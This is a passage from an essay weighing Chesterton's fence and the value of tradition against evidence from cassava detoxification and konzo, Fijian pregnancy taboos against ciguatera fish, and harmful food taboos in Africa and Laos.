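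A defender of custom can reply that one person's experience is even narrower, and that experiments can affect people who did not choose them. A cook who leaves out a step in preparing a poisonous root also puts her children at risk. Mill's point about judgement is harder to answer, because it does not depend on whether the custom works. Burke could reply only that nobody has time to think everything through, which is true but does not justify refusing to think about a particular custom.

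Mill's most damaging argument is in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He accepts that a widespread practice can deserve some trust if people adopted it or kept it up because experience showed that it served a good end. But he says that men's authority over women began with superior strength, and that nobody had ever tried the alternative. A practice that has never had a competitor has not been tested, however old it is. Hayek could not easily disagree, because his own theory requires groups with different rules. In a passage reprinted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he traces Mill's case for tolerance to human ignorance, which is also the basis of his own case for keeping rules that have worked.

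Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, thought that people should treat traditions much as scientists treat theories. People cannot question all their traditions at once, because they need some to examine the others. But they can examine any one of them and keep it, change it or drop it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he recommended reforming institutions piece by piece, starting with the worst evils. If people make one small change at a time, they have some chance of seeing what it did and undoing it. They don't need to know what a custom is for before they start, as long as they can find out when they have made a mistake.

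Hayek cites Popper's book with approval when he argues for piecemeal change, so the two men disagree less than it might seem. But some mistakes are hard to find with Popper's method. People may not connect an illness with a step they stopped taking ten years earlier. A small trial can also mislead if a custom works only when most people follow it. One household that lets its animals near the village well may notice no difference, although the water would soon be foul if every household did the same. In such cases a critic of the custom has to understand something about how it works before a trial can teach him anything, so Chesterton's rule still applies.

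Another objection is that Chesterton's rule puts the whole burden of proof on the reformer, who has to discover a custom's purpose while its defenders need not know one. However long he searches, they can always say he may have missed the real purpose. The search also takes time and money, which the people a custom hurts are often least able to spare.

The best reply is that people have lived with the custom, while a proposal has no record. Burke refused to take the reformers' "promise rather than the performance of the Constitution". This difference justifies some burden on the reformer, but how much depends on whether the custom's record is evidence about the harm he is complaining of. It cannot justify a burden that nobody could meet. Once a reformer has made a reasonable search for the custom's function, its defenders should have to suggest what that function might be and how someone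 could check. Burke's view leaves room for this, since he allowed that a great grievance could justify change.

### How much explanation to ask for

How much people should know before dropping a custom depends on what happens if they are wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the custom protects people, *n* the number who give it up in a trial, *h* the harm each would suffer per year without its protection, and *d* the number of years before anyone notices the harm. If returning to the custom stops the harm, the expected loss from the trial is *q* × *n* × *h* × *d*.

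An abandoned practice cannot always be restored. The mayor of Norwich could have let brewers charge a penny for barm and returned to a farthing a year later. If the whole city had thrown out its barm to see whether anyone needed it, replacing it would have been much harder. Skills are especially easy to lose, as the Polar Inuit found with their kayaks. A group that drops a difficult technique can protect itself by having a few members keep practising it. If a mistake would be permanent, people should try to learn what each step does before they leave any out.

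The expected loss from a trial grows with *n*, the number of households that take part. If ten households give up a custom instead of ten thousand, the expected loss is a thousand times smaller, and neighbours who keep the custom provide a comparison. A government that abolishes a custom everywhere on the same day has neither advantage, so it should ask for a much better explanation than a family needs before trying something new.

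When dropping a custom causes harm only after a long delay, a trial does more damage and is less informative. Researchers can wash hands in cold water and count the bacteria the same afternoon, so they can test that change safely without a theory about temperature. If leaving out a step would cause paralysis after fifteen years, two years without symptoms are almost no evidence that the step is unnecessary. In that case, people need evidence about the mechanism, such as a measurement of how much poison is left in the food.

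They have to weigh all this against the burden of keeping the custom while they study it. If the custom burdens each of *N* people by an amount *c* every year and does nothing for them, each year of further study adds a needless burden of *N* × *c*. A short prayer over the seed corn is almost no burden, so farmers can keep saying it for centuries without an explanation. If a custom makes parents withhold water from a child with diarrhoea, the child may die while people are still looking for its purpose. Parents should stop at once unless someone can name a worse harm that the custom prevents.

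## Cassava detoxification and how much its practitioners understand

Cassava, or manioc, is the standard example of a food that people make safe without knowing why their method works. More than 600 million people live mainly on bitter varieties of this shrub, whose starchy roots can poison anyone who eats them raw. Chemists can measure how much poison remains after each step of preparation, and doctors have recorded what happens to people who skip steps. This evidence is much better than that for nardoo, so cassava is a better test of how well people understand a recipe that protects them.

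### How the poison forms

An intact root holds most of its cyanide in a sugar compound called linamarin. As Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, explain, the plant stores linamarin inside its cells and keeps an enzyme, linamarase, in the cell walls. When an insect chews the root or a cook grates it, the cells break and the two mix. The poison then forms in two steps:

linamarin → acetone cyanohydrin + glucose

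acetone cyanohydrin → acetone + hydrogen cyanide

Hydrogen cyanide can kill, but it is a gas in a warm kitchen, so much of it escapes if people break up the cassava root well before they eat it.

The order of the steps matters. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* (2009) rates pounding or crushing as the best way to remove linamarin, because it exposes the linamarin to the enzyme that breaks it down. A newcomer who relied on the obvious way to make food safe, cooking, and boiled the root whole would remove much less linamarin, because heat destroys the enzyme. Fermentation has mixed effects, because some of the bacteria break down linamarin themselves, but the acid they produce makes acetone cyanohydrin last longer, even at 100°C.

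The body can convert small amounts of cyanide into thiocyanate and excrete it in urine. The conversion requires sulphur from protein, and cassava roots contain little protein, so the same cassava bread can be safe for someone who also eats fish but dangerous for someone who eats little else. A large dose of cyanide causes dizziness, headache and vomiting, usually within four to six hours. Researchers have linked smaller doses over longer periods to nerve damage and, where people also lack iodine, to goitre.

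### The Tukanoan recipe

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mostly toxic cassava, and know it. They call the toxic varieties *kii* and the safe one *makasera*. In the 1980s the anthropologist Darna Dufour measured 14 of their varieties. Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson (2022), in *Improving Safety of Cassava Products*, report that the toxic ones could release about 310 to 561 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide per kilogram of fresh root, and the safe one about 170. Even the safe one was well above 50 milligrams, the current international limit for roots sold as sweet cassava.

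Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day making these roots edible. Henrich describes the process in *The Secret of Our Success*:

1. They scrape and grate the roots, which breaks the cells and starts the reaction.
2. They wash the pulp and separate it into fibre, starch and liquid.
3. They boil the liquid, which becomes a drink.
4. They leave the fibre and starch to stand for about two days.
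5. They bake the fibre and starch into bread.

Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages. According to Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, it fell at each stage and ended at a negligible amount. For comparison, the Codex Alimentarius, the food code of the UN's food and health agencies, allows at most 10 milligrams per kilogram (10 parts per million, or ppm) in cassava flour.

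People make Brazilian dry flour without a long wait, so it gives an idea of how much cyanide remains when a cook skips that step. In one set of measurements, the roots contained 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. Grinding reduced this only to 149, but pressing out the juice brought it down to 68, and roasting to 5. If the same share remained in roots as toxic as the Tukanoans', the flour would contain about 10 to 18 milligrams per kilogram. This is only a rough guide for bread, which is not roasted flour, but it suggests that a cook who skipped the wait might serve her family slightly too much cyanide every day without making anyone ill that evening.

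### Why wait two days?

Henrich's argument depends on that kind of small, repeated excess. He imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that all this work is meant to remove the bitter taste. By leaving out steps, she finds a quicker method that removes the bitterness and upsets nobody's stomach, which gives her more time for her children. Years later her family develops the symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning, and she has no reason to connect them with the change she made.

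She could not have learned from her neighbours either, because they all process their cassava properly and she would hardly ever have seen a case of cyanide poisoning. Henrich concludes that nobody could have worked out the last steps by reasoning, and that people keep them because evolution has made humans inclined to trust inherited practices over their own experience. In their review of his book, Laland and Rendell (2017) say that no single person invented the process and that it developed over a long time.

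Mercier and Morin agree that people needed many generations to develop the technique, but they doubt that its users follow it on trust. The early steps are hard work, but they obviously remove the bitterness and prevent sudden, violent sickness. Only the wait seems to need a special explanation, so Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether it affects the taste.

She replied that it does. As the dough ferments, the bread becomes more like sourdough and its texture improves, and people often remarked on how good a particular woman's bread was. Dufour also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort". On this account, a woman who leaves her dough for two days is acting much like a baker who lets dough rise overnight. She can taste the improvement, so she has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on faith in her ancestors.

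Mercier and Morin write as if the cassava is boiled before it rests, but in the process described above, women boil only the liquid, and the solids have only been washed. If the solids still taste bitter at that point, women have an even clearer reason to let them rest. If they don't, then, as Henrich supposes, women can't detect the remaining cyanide by taste.

Dufour's reply does not settle the question, because the taste may be learned. She herself called it a strong cultural preference. People tend to like the food they grew up with, so Tukanoans may enjoy sour bread because their mothers always let the dough stand. If so, the custom produced the taste, and something else must explain how the custom began. Mercier and Morin accept this and propose a test in which people from several cultures try bread made from dough that has stood for a few days and bread made from dough that has not.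 If people who have never eaten either kind generally prefer the bread from the older dough, taste could explain why the Tukanoans' ancestors started letting it stand.

The opposite result would be less decisive. If only Tukanoans liked the sour bread, copying might explain how the habit of waiting began, but each new generation would learn to like the bread as children and would then have its own reason to keep waiting.

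Neither result would show that the women know what the wait does for their health, just as a cook who likes garlic may not know that it kills bacteria. If someone found a quicker way to get the same flavour, a woman who waits only for sourness might reasonably switch to it, with no way of telling whether it removed as much cyanide.

It is also unclear how much the wait protects the Tukanoans. *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, a reply to Henrich's argument, quotes a researcher who says that none of the African disorders linked to cassava has turned up among them or similar Amazonian peoples. The reply suggests, without evidence, that their bodies may have evolved to deal with cyanide better. A simpler possibility is that Amazonian peoples who eat plenty of fish get the sulphur they need. Their good health shows that their whole way of life works, and Dufour's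 measurements show that the process removes the poison. Learning what the two-day wait contributes would require comparing people who wait with people who don't.

### Why women grow the toxic kinds

The Tukanoans could avoid most of this work by growing safer varieties of cassava. But in ten of their gardens and a control plot, the toxic varieties yielded more, probably because insects and disease did them less damage. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, think these higher yields may explain why the Tukanoans rely on toxic roots. Yet women choose which varieties to plant mainly by the food they want to make. Wilson and Dufour suggest that present-day growers can ignore yield because earlier growers had already selected productive plants.

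If they are right, this is another choice whose main benefit differs from the reason people give for it. It also fits both accounts of where good practices come from. Earlier growers may have noticed which plants did best and deliberately kept them, and their descendants may have inherited the plants without needing to think about yield.

Farmers elsewhere can explain clearly why they choose bitter cassava. In Malawi, women told Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues that it discouraged theft, made finer and whiter flour, and kept them from running out of food. Women who headed their own households and had little protection especially valued it. Thieves and most animals can't eat a bitter root straight from the ground. The women were also very good at judging a root's toxicity by its bitterness. They didn't know the chemical structure of linamarin, but they knew which roots needed processing, and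 they used the poison to protect their crop.

### Did cassava reach Africa without its recipe?

Henrich also relies on the story that Hoffman objected to, in which Africans adopted cassava without the South American processing methods, and adds that cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa hundreds of years later. If this were the whole story, it would show how dangerous a crop can be when people adopt it without the customs for processing it.

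Portuguese traders introduced cassava on the African coast before 1600, and Africans carried it inland over the next two or three centuries (Carter, Fresco and colleagues, 1997, *Introduction and diffusion of cassava in Africa*). In the Congo, people at first prepared it in the simplest way, by slicing and boiling it (Nweke, Spencer and Lynam, 2002, *The Cassava Transformation*). Sweet cassava is normally cooked this way, so the practice does not prove that they lacked a detoxification method they needed.

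Some of the recipes did cross the Atlantic. Nweke and colleagues say that the method for making gari, a granular food made from grated and fermented cassava, reached the island of São Tomé in about 1780 and helped the crop spread in West Africa. FAO, the UN's food agency, thinks that African processing methods probably came from tropical America, especially north-eastern Brazil, and that people may have adapted them from how they already prepared yams. Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues point out that West Africans already knew how to treat toxic yams. That experience would have given them a good idea of what to try on bitter cassava.

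So cassava probably reached Africa before some of the recipes for preparing it, by nearly two centuries in the case of gari, but Africans had other ways to process it. African methods can also work very well. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* reports that crushing and sun-drying removes 96 to 99% of the cyanide, and soaking and sun-drying about 98%. Even after 98% is removed, though, a root that started with 500 milligrams per kilogram would still have 10 left, and drying concentrates what remains. Places where people have taken up cassava recently have been especially prone to epidemics of poisoning, which gives Henrich's argument some support. But most of the people who suffer from cassava in Africa today live where everyone knows how to prepare it.

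### Konzo

The worst result of badly processed cassava is konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. It comes on suddenly, usually in less than a week, after several weeks of eating little except high-cyanide cassava, and does not get worse afterwards. Some people with konzo can still walk unaided, some need sticks, and some cannot walk at all. Most people affected are children over three or women of childbearing age.

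Nzwalo and Cliff count 6,788 konzo cases in published reports up to 2009, about 86% of them in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Mozambique. The real number is certainly much higher, because the disease affects poor people in remote places. Unofficial reports estimated 100,000 cases in the DRC alone in 2000. Doctors have also mistaken konzo for polio, and in Mozambique in 1981 they first suspected a virus.

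Even scientists don't have the fourth kind of knowledge, exactly how cassava causes the damage, but they know enough about the first three to prevent the disease. Most of the evidence that cyanide is the cause comes from comparing whole communities, although patients also tend to have high levels of it in their blood. No other source of cyanide is known to cause similar damage, so linamarin itself or acetone cyanohydrin may be partly responsible.

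People affected by konzo have often blamed something other than food. In the Congo, "konzo" was the name of a fetish that hunters used with their traps to weaken an animal's legs. When a person's legs failed, people thought he had misused the fetish and was suffering sorcery or divine punishment. This supports Henrich's claim that slow harm from food is hard to trace, even when the result is as striking as paralysis.

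Yet people can know that cassava needs long processing without connecting it to konzo. The Swedish doctor Hans Rosling investigated the 1981 outbreak in Mozambique, which paralysed more than 1,000 people. In a passage from his book *Factfulness*, which a reader posted under Mercier and Morin's essay, he wrote that everyone in the area knew the roots needed three days of processing, and nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Then the harvest failed across the country, and the government began paying record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry, and ate roots straight from the fields.

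Mercier replied that these sounded like acute symptoms, which would explain why people knew not to eat raw cassava. But Rosling was describing a paralytic disease, and konzo begins abruptly but only after weeks of exposure. More importantly, the farmers knew the rule and broke it because they were hungry, whereas Henrich's imaginary mother reasons her way out of the tradition. A chemist who understood the risk better might have done the same as the farmers.

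Drought makes cassava harder to detoxify because a plant short of water produces two to four times as much linamarin as usual. A recipe that is good enough in a normal year may then fail even if people follow it exactly. Mozambican villagers do notice when their food begins to make them sick, and many switch from sun-drying the roots to fermenting them in heaps, which roughly halves the cyanide in the flour. That still leaves one to two times the usual amount, which is too much for people who have little else to eat. The villagers can tell from acute sickness that something is wrong, but not how much more processing the roots need.

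During wars, people may have to cut the processing short, and others may steal the flour they have made. Trade also encourages shortcuts. In Kahemba, a badly affected district of the DRC, women are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights, but they often soak them for less when traders are buying heavily. This is risky because a short soak can leave most of the cyanide in the roots. In one set of Brazilian measurements, the cyanide in soaking roots fell only from 321 to 297 milligrams per kilogram in the first day, but was down to 64 after four days.

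A mother in Kahemba would find it very hard to discover this by watching her neighbours. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* (Kashala-Abotnes, Sombo and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 114 households there, 61 of which had a member with konzo. About 20% of the affected households reported soaking for fewer than three nights, compared with 23% of the others. These answers may not describe what a family did in the months before someone fell ill, but anyone who compared households this way would have concluded that the length of soaking made no difference. Although nearly four-fifths of the households said they soaked for at least three nights, the flour contained 52 ppm of cyanide on average, about five times the limit.

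The same survey suggests that cassava can do harm that no parent would see. Young children whose families' flour contained more cyanide did worse on tests of development, though none was a registered konzo patient. Chen and Wu (2024), in *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, used the survey to estimate the effect across the DRC. They assumed that each extra milligram per kilogram in the flour lowers a child's IQ by 0.19 points, so the typical flour, at 12.5 milligrams, would lower it by about 2.4 points. The figure depends on one small survey that could not prove cause and effect, since poorer families may differ in many ways. But if it is even roughly right, this is a better example of Henrich's hidden harm than konzo is, because nobody can see that a child would have scored two points higher on a different diet.

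### Teaching people an extra step

Researchers have developed a simple way to remove cyanide that remains in finished flour. Women mix the flour with water, spread it in a thin layer, and leave it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade while the cyanide escapes as gas. They then use the flour to cook their usual porridge. In an early trial in Mozambique, women found this "wetting method" easy and liked the porridge, which had lost its bitter taste.

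In 2010 researchers taught the method to women in Kay Kalenge, a village in the DRC with 34 cases of konzo. No new cases appeared over the next 18 months, and the women were still using the method five years later. It also spread by word of mouth to three neighbouring villages. In six other Congolese villages, between 68% and 94% of households used it.

Uptake in Mozambique was much lower. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that began there in 2012. The team handed out posters, bowls and mats, and trained 30 senior women in each village, who then taught others. Field workers returned several times to encourage the women. Even so, only 30 to 40% of households in Acordos de Lusaka and Mujocojo used the wetting method, and fewer did in Cava.

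The children's exposure still fell. The share with dangerously high thiocyanate in their urine went from 52 to 17% in Cava, from 10% to none in Acordos de Lusaka, and from 6 to 4% in Mujocojo. The project had no comparison villages, so some of the improvement may have come from better weather or a change in diet. At the end of the project, only Mujocojo's flour averaged below the 10 ppm limit.

Nhassico and colleagues think people adopt the method where they can see the disease. In the affected part of the DRC, more people were getting konzo every year. The three Mozambican villages had enough rain after 2005 and recorded only five new cases between 2007 and 2012, so women there had little reason to do extra work every day. If this is right, people were responding sensibly to what they saw, but it was a poor guide to the danger, because the next drought could bring konzo back before they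 had taken up the method. This explanation also suggests that better-tasting porridge was not enough to persuade most households, although Mercier and Morin could fairly answer that these women had not grown up with the taste.

The explanation fits the contrast between the two countries better than it fits the differences within Mozambique. Cava had 48 of the three villages' 77 konzo cases, including some from an epidemic as recent as 2005, but it had the lowest uptake. Acordos de Lusaka had no new cases in the years before the project, but it did as well as Mujocojo, which had three. Nhassico and colleagues suggest that Cava, where fewer women received training, may have had practical difficulties. The quality of teaching may matter as much as whether people can see a reason for a new step.

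## Whether food taboos protect the people who keep them

The effect of a food taboo is harder to measure than the amount of cyanide a cassava recipe removes, because a taboo that works prevents illnesses that would otherwise have happened. Pregnant women in many societies avoid certain foods on the advice of older relatives. The best evidence that such a rule protects people comes from Fiji. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) compared the foods that women avoided there with the ones that poison people.

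### Poisonous fish on Yasawa Island

The study covered three villages on Yasawa, a small outer island where people grow yams and cassava and get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of these fish contain ciguatera toxins. A microscopic organism that lives among seaweed produces the toxins, which build up as larger fish eat smaller ones, so a big barracuda or moray eel may contain enough to make a person ill. Victims vomit, ache and have diarrhoea, and cold water may seem to burn their skin. The worst symptoms last about a week on average, and a few people die. The toxins can also harm a fetus or pass into breast milk. Most fish of the dangerous kinds are safe to eat, but only a laboratory test can identify the toxic ones.

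Fijian interviewers asked mothers which foods were taboo, first letting them make their own lists and then going through a checklist of 17 foods. The checklist included three of the most toxic kinds of fish (moray eels, barracuda and rock cod) and two moderately toxic sea animals (sharks and sea turtles). For each of these five, over 87% of the 70 women asked about pregnancy said it was taboo. No other food reached 40%, and seven, including yams, fruit and shellfish, stayed below 5%.

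The researchers' choice of checklist could have made the match look better than it was, but the women's own lists followed the same pattern. The only other fish most women named was red snapper, which is also highly toxic, and nobody named any of the seven kinds that local men speared most often.

The rules loosen after birth. The share of women who considered sharks taboo fell from 87% during pregnancy to 52% during breastfeeding, and the share for sea turtles fell from 90% to 30%. Henrich and Henrich suggest that nursing mothers need more food, so the rules against the least toxic animals are no longer worth keeping. They say they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

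### How much poisoning the taboos prevent

The interviewers also asked 75 women, with 269 pregnancies between them, when they had suffered fish poisoning. The reduction in each period is 1 − *r*/0.070, where *r* is the yearly rate of poisoning in that period and 0.070 is the rate when women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding.

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
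| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | – |
| Whole pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

Henrich and Henrich published the last two rows as rounded figures, 30% for pregnancy and 60% for breastfeeding. The last 28 weeks are a fairer test than the whole pregnancy, because many women find all fish disgusting in the first three months and would eat less of it even without a taboo.

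The average woman spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference in rates, they prevent roughly one poisoning for every four women over their lifetimes. The benefit is modest, but it comes when a poisoning could also harm a baby. The averages also imply only about nine poisonings in all 269 pregnancies, so a few forgotten or misdated illnesses could noticeably change the result for pregnancy.

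The study could not compare women who kept the taboos with women who ignored them, because hardly anyone ignored them. It instead compares the same women at different times of life, and they may have changed other habits when they were pregnant or nursing. Henrich and Henrich write that the figures "do not decisively show" that the taboos reduce poisoning. They answer the suggestion that nursing mothers simply lost their taste for fish by reporting that nearly all of these mothers said they craved it.

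Fish poisoning falls less during pregnancy than one might expect. When 43 villagers named the fish that had last poisoned them, the four most common answers were barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel. Pregnant women say they avoid all four, yet their risk of poisoning was still more than two-thirds of the usual level. Some may have broken the taboos. Pregnancy also makes women more sensitive to toxins, so they might have become ill from mildly toxic fish that would not normally affect them. In that case, the taboos prevent more poisoning than the measured reduction shows. The taboos are meant to protect babies, but nobody compared miscarriages or babies' health.

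### What the villagers knew

People on Yasawa knew about the danger from experience. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning, and those who had been poisoned averaged about two episodes. In a supplement to the paper, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich explain that villagers call both the illness and the fish that cause it *ika gaga*, or "poison fish". Their accounts of the symptoms closely match doctors' descriptions of ciguatera. When women listed the pregnancy taboos, 80% mentioned either "poison fish" or fish so big that they have to be sliced with a bush knife. Size is a sensible warning sign because the toxins build up in large predators.

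They were much less clear about why the rule applied to pregnancy. Everyone else ate these fish regularly, and moray eels and turtles were prized foods. Women also avoided sharks and turtles in pregnancy, although villagers did not count them as poison fish. Most women thought eating a taboo animal would harm the baby, but they disagreed about how. Some said shark would give it rough skin, or moray eel would give it "smelly joints". Many did not know, and some said nothing would happen.

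About two-thirds of the mothers could describe a case or two in which breaking a taboo had done harm. But many told the same few stories with different details, and they had no story for most of the taboo species. Henrich and Henrich conclude that women learn the rule first and pick up reasons for it later.

That is probably true of women today, but it does not show how the rule began. A woman who had been ill for a week after eating barracuda could easily suspect that it would be worse for an unborn child, and she might accept the risk for herself but not for her baby. The insight account of useful practices can therefore explain much of the rule, though it explains the inclusion of sharks and turtles less well. The taboo is only partly opaque, because women knew which fish were most dangerous, even if they did not know what the poison could do to a fetus.

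The villages enforced the rule mildly. Most women said people would be angry with someone who broke it and would scold her, often explaining that she could hurt the baby. Nobody expected a harsher punishment. Hayek would probably have accepted a penalty this mild.

### Who taught the women

Henrich and Henrich asked women how they had learned the taboos, without suggesting that anybody had taught them. Across the three villages, 77% mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers and 37% their mothers-in-law. Only 4% mentioned their own experience, and those women had all learned from other people too.

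In two of the villages, Teci and Dalomo, 31% also mentioned elders and 23% mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of medicine, childbirth and infant care. When the researchers asked everyone over seven there to name the wise women, people named 61 individuals, but only 25 got more than five nominations and three got more than 25. One woman got 60, nearly twice as many as the next. Older women and those with a reputation for knowing medicinal plants tended to get more nominations.

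Henrich and Henrich take this as evidence of prestige bias, a preference for copying people whom others already respect. In their view, learning the taboos from family takes little effort, and a minority who also consult wise women correct the errors that would otherwise build up. The third village, Bukama, fits this argument less well. Nobody there mentioned wise women and only 8% mentioned elders, yet its taboos were the same as in the other villages except for octopus. A luxury hotel had opened on Bukama's land in 1992 and employed about three-quarters of its adults, which may have changed whom people respect. Henrich and Henrich predict that its taboos will drift over the next few generations. Bukama shows that families can keep the rules intact for some years without much help from wise women.

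Placek, Madhivanan and Hagen (2017), in *Innate food aversions and culturally transmitted food taboos in pregnant women*, found an even stronger role for families near Mysore in south-west India. They interviewed 102 pregnant women, of whom 72 came from farming villages and 30 were Jenu Kurubas, former hunter-gatherers whom the government had moved out of the forest. The women learned about 76% of their food avoidances from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, and 1.4% from doctors, nurses and health workers, although they often named health professionals as people they went to for advice about diet. Nobody mentioned anyone like the Fijian wise women.

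Henrich and Henrich expect people to rely on their families when a custom is well established and to look outside the family when it is not. The Jenu Kurubas' way of life had changed more recently than the farmers', but they relied even more on their mothers. Local people told Placek and colleagues that women follow their families' advice because they trust it more, not because it is easier to get.

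### Foods that women avoided needlessly

Some women on Yasawa also avoided foods that are safe. During pregnancy, 37% considered octopus taboo, about a fifth pork, and 19% freshwater eels. Twenty percent avoided porcupine fish, which is poisonous but safe if the cook knows how to prepare it.

Henrich and Henrich think that women who had heard conflicting advice about freshwater eels guessed from what they knew about moray eels. Adults in the villages did see the two as similar, although the eels live in different places and only the moray carries the toxin. Women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the majority about other foods 87% of the time, compared with 93% for other women, which is consistent with their having learned the rules less clearly. But most foods on the list were not taboo, so a woman who tended to say yes to any question about taboos would also have disagreed with the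 majority more often.

The researchers suggest that people readily accept a taboo on pork because meat often carries parasites and germs. They think octopus arouses suspicion because it is hard to classify. When they asked 140 adults what kind of animal squid and octopus were, 44% said fish and 39% said some other animal, whereas over 90% agreed that sharks were fish. These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to fit to the results because the researchers chose a different one for each food. The mistaken taboos did little harm on Yasawa, where women had plenty of other things to eat.

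### Papaya, rabbits and big babies

In Mysore, 70% of the women avoided at least one fruit, most often papaya or jackfruit. Of the 51 who avoided papaya, 45 said it could cause a miscarriage or otherwise harm the fetus. Women across South and South-East Asia use papaya to end pregnancies, and Placek and colleagues count the taboo as protective. That use shows that the belief in papaya's danger is widespread, but not that ripe papaya is dangerous in the amounts a woman would normally eat. Only three of the 102 women knew anyone who had had a bad pregnancy after eating a particular food.

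If papaya is safe in ordinary amounts, the taboo needlessly deprives these women of food, and nearly a third of them were going hungry. Placek had found similar rules in Tamil Nadu, where villagers believed that mangoes, black grapes and papaya caused miscarriage or discoloured a baby's skin. She told Ferguson, in *Culture affects food aversions of pregnant women*, that local health officials were worried about poorly fed women refusing nutritious food that was available to them.

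*Food taboos during pregnancy* (Maggiulli, Rufo and colleagues, 2022) collected 263 taboos from 32 studies around the world and sorted them by the reasons people gave. About 24% of the taboos were meant to prevent a big baby or a difficult birth, and 37% to prevent some other specific harm, such as miscarriage. The remaining 39% had no clear link to a physical danger. For instance, people in one society avoided armadillo so that the child would not be as fearful as one.

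Maggiulli and colleagues cite the Fijian taboos as a case in which people have correctly identified the cause of an illness. They think that some Indian beliefs about plants and miscarriage are plausible but hard to test. In other cases the problem is real but people blame the wrong food, as with a rule in Kazakhstan against eating rabbit during pregnancy in case the baby has a cleft lip. The survey can't show how many taboos work, because it classifies the reasons given for them, not their effects. It also left out every taboo for which the original study gave no reason, and these may include the most opaque ones.

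Fear of a big baby explained a third of the taboos in farming societies, but only one of the 74 from people who farmed little or not at all. Maggiulli and colleagues point out that starchy diets can make babies larger, and that obstructed labour kills many women in places with poor medical care. A rule against bread and bananas late in pregnancy might therefore save some mothers. But about a third of the taboos in this group were against animal foods such as eggs, milk and meat. Mothers need protein, and small babies are more likely to die. Maggiulli and colleagues had too little information about what women ate to say whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

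### Taboos that leave women short of food

In Africa, food taboos often forbid what pregnant women most need. *Cultural and Traditional Dietary Practices Among African Pregnant Women* reviewed 13 studies, and in 11 of them women avoided protein-rich foods, most often meat and eggs. *Undernutrition and associated factors among pregnant women attending antenatal care* reports that women in the Afar region of Ethiopia avoided meat, eggs and milk because they feared a big baby and a long labour. *Influence of food taboos of the Mijikenda on the nutritional status* reports that among the Mijikenda of Kenya, the taboos on eggs, fish, beef and chicken apply to women and children but not to men. These taboos leave more meat for the men, whether or not anyone intended that.

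Such taboos are still common. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* found that 56% of pregnant women kept at least one, while surveys elsewhere in Ethiopia have found rates from 11.5% to 67.4%. *Unravelling taboos and cultural beliefs associated with hidden hunger* reports a rate of 27.9% among pregnant and breastfeeding women in a district of eastern Uganda.

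These percentages are weak evidence of how much harm the taboos do. A rule against meat makes no difference to a woman who can't afford it, and poverty may explain much of the poor nutrition that researchers find alongside the taboos. The harm also varies widely within a community. Placek and colleagues cite research in the Congo basin that found taboos reduced some people's calorie intake by up to 9%, with pregnant women among the worst affected.

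In Laos, many women eat a very restricted diet after giving birth, which can endanger their babies. Some live on rice, salt and herbal tea for the first few weeks. Polished white rice contains very little thiamine, which breastfed babies get from their mothers' milk, so a baby whose mother eats almost nothing else can develop beriberi and die of heart failure.

Barennes, Sengkhamyong and colleagues (2015), in *Beriberi (Thiamine Deficiency) and High Infant Mortality in Northern Laos*, surveyed 22 villages where doctors had found cases of beriberi. Of 468 babies born alive, 50 had died. *Thiamine deficiency in pregnancy and lactation* reports that accounts of the deaths suggested beriberi in 17 cases, or 3.6% of live births. A later review, *Infantile thiamine deficiency in South and Southeast Asia*, reports that all the mothers in the survey ate polished rice, 98% had kept the food restrictions,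 and 47% had symptoms of thiamine deficiency.

The Lao survey has the same weakness as the Fijian one. Almost every mother followed the custom, so there was no comparison group, and the rice may have done more harm than the taboos. The diet may also have been safer when people pounded their rice by hand, which leaves more thiamine in the grain. But it is hard to see how giving up fish, meat and vegetables could have helped women who were already short of thiamine.

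### Telling protective taboos from harmful ones

Lao and Fijian mothers have much the same reasons to trust their food rules. Nearly everyone around them follows the rules, which are supposed to protect the baby. *Thiamine fortification strategies in low‐ and middle‐income settings* reports that women in South-East Asia restrict their diets to heal after the birth, prevent illness and produce good milk, though some say only that close relatives passed the rules on to them. A mother can't tell which rule works from how many people follow it or from her own mother's good intentions in teaching it.

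The reason people give for a taboo is not much help in judging whether it protects them, either. Moray eel can be poisonous, so avoiding it can protect people even if their reason, that it causes smelly joints, is a poor one. A large baby can make labour dangerous, but that does not make it wise for a badly fed woman to give up eggs to keep her baby small.

The Fijian result is also no basis for estimating how many food taboos are protective. Henrich and Henrich looked for an effect on Yasawa because they already suspected that fish poisoning was a serious problem there. Their study is good evidence that a taboo can closely match a hidden danger and some evidence that it reduces illness, but it is no reason to presume that an unstudied taboo does the same.

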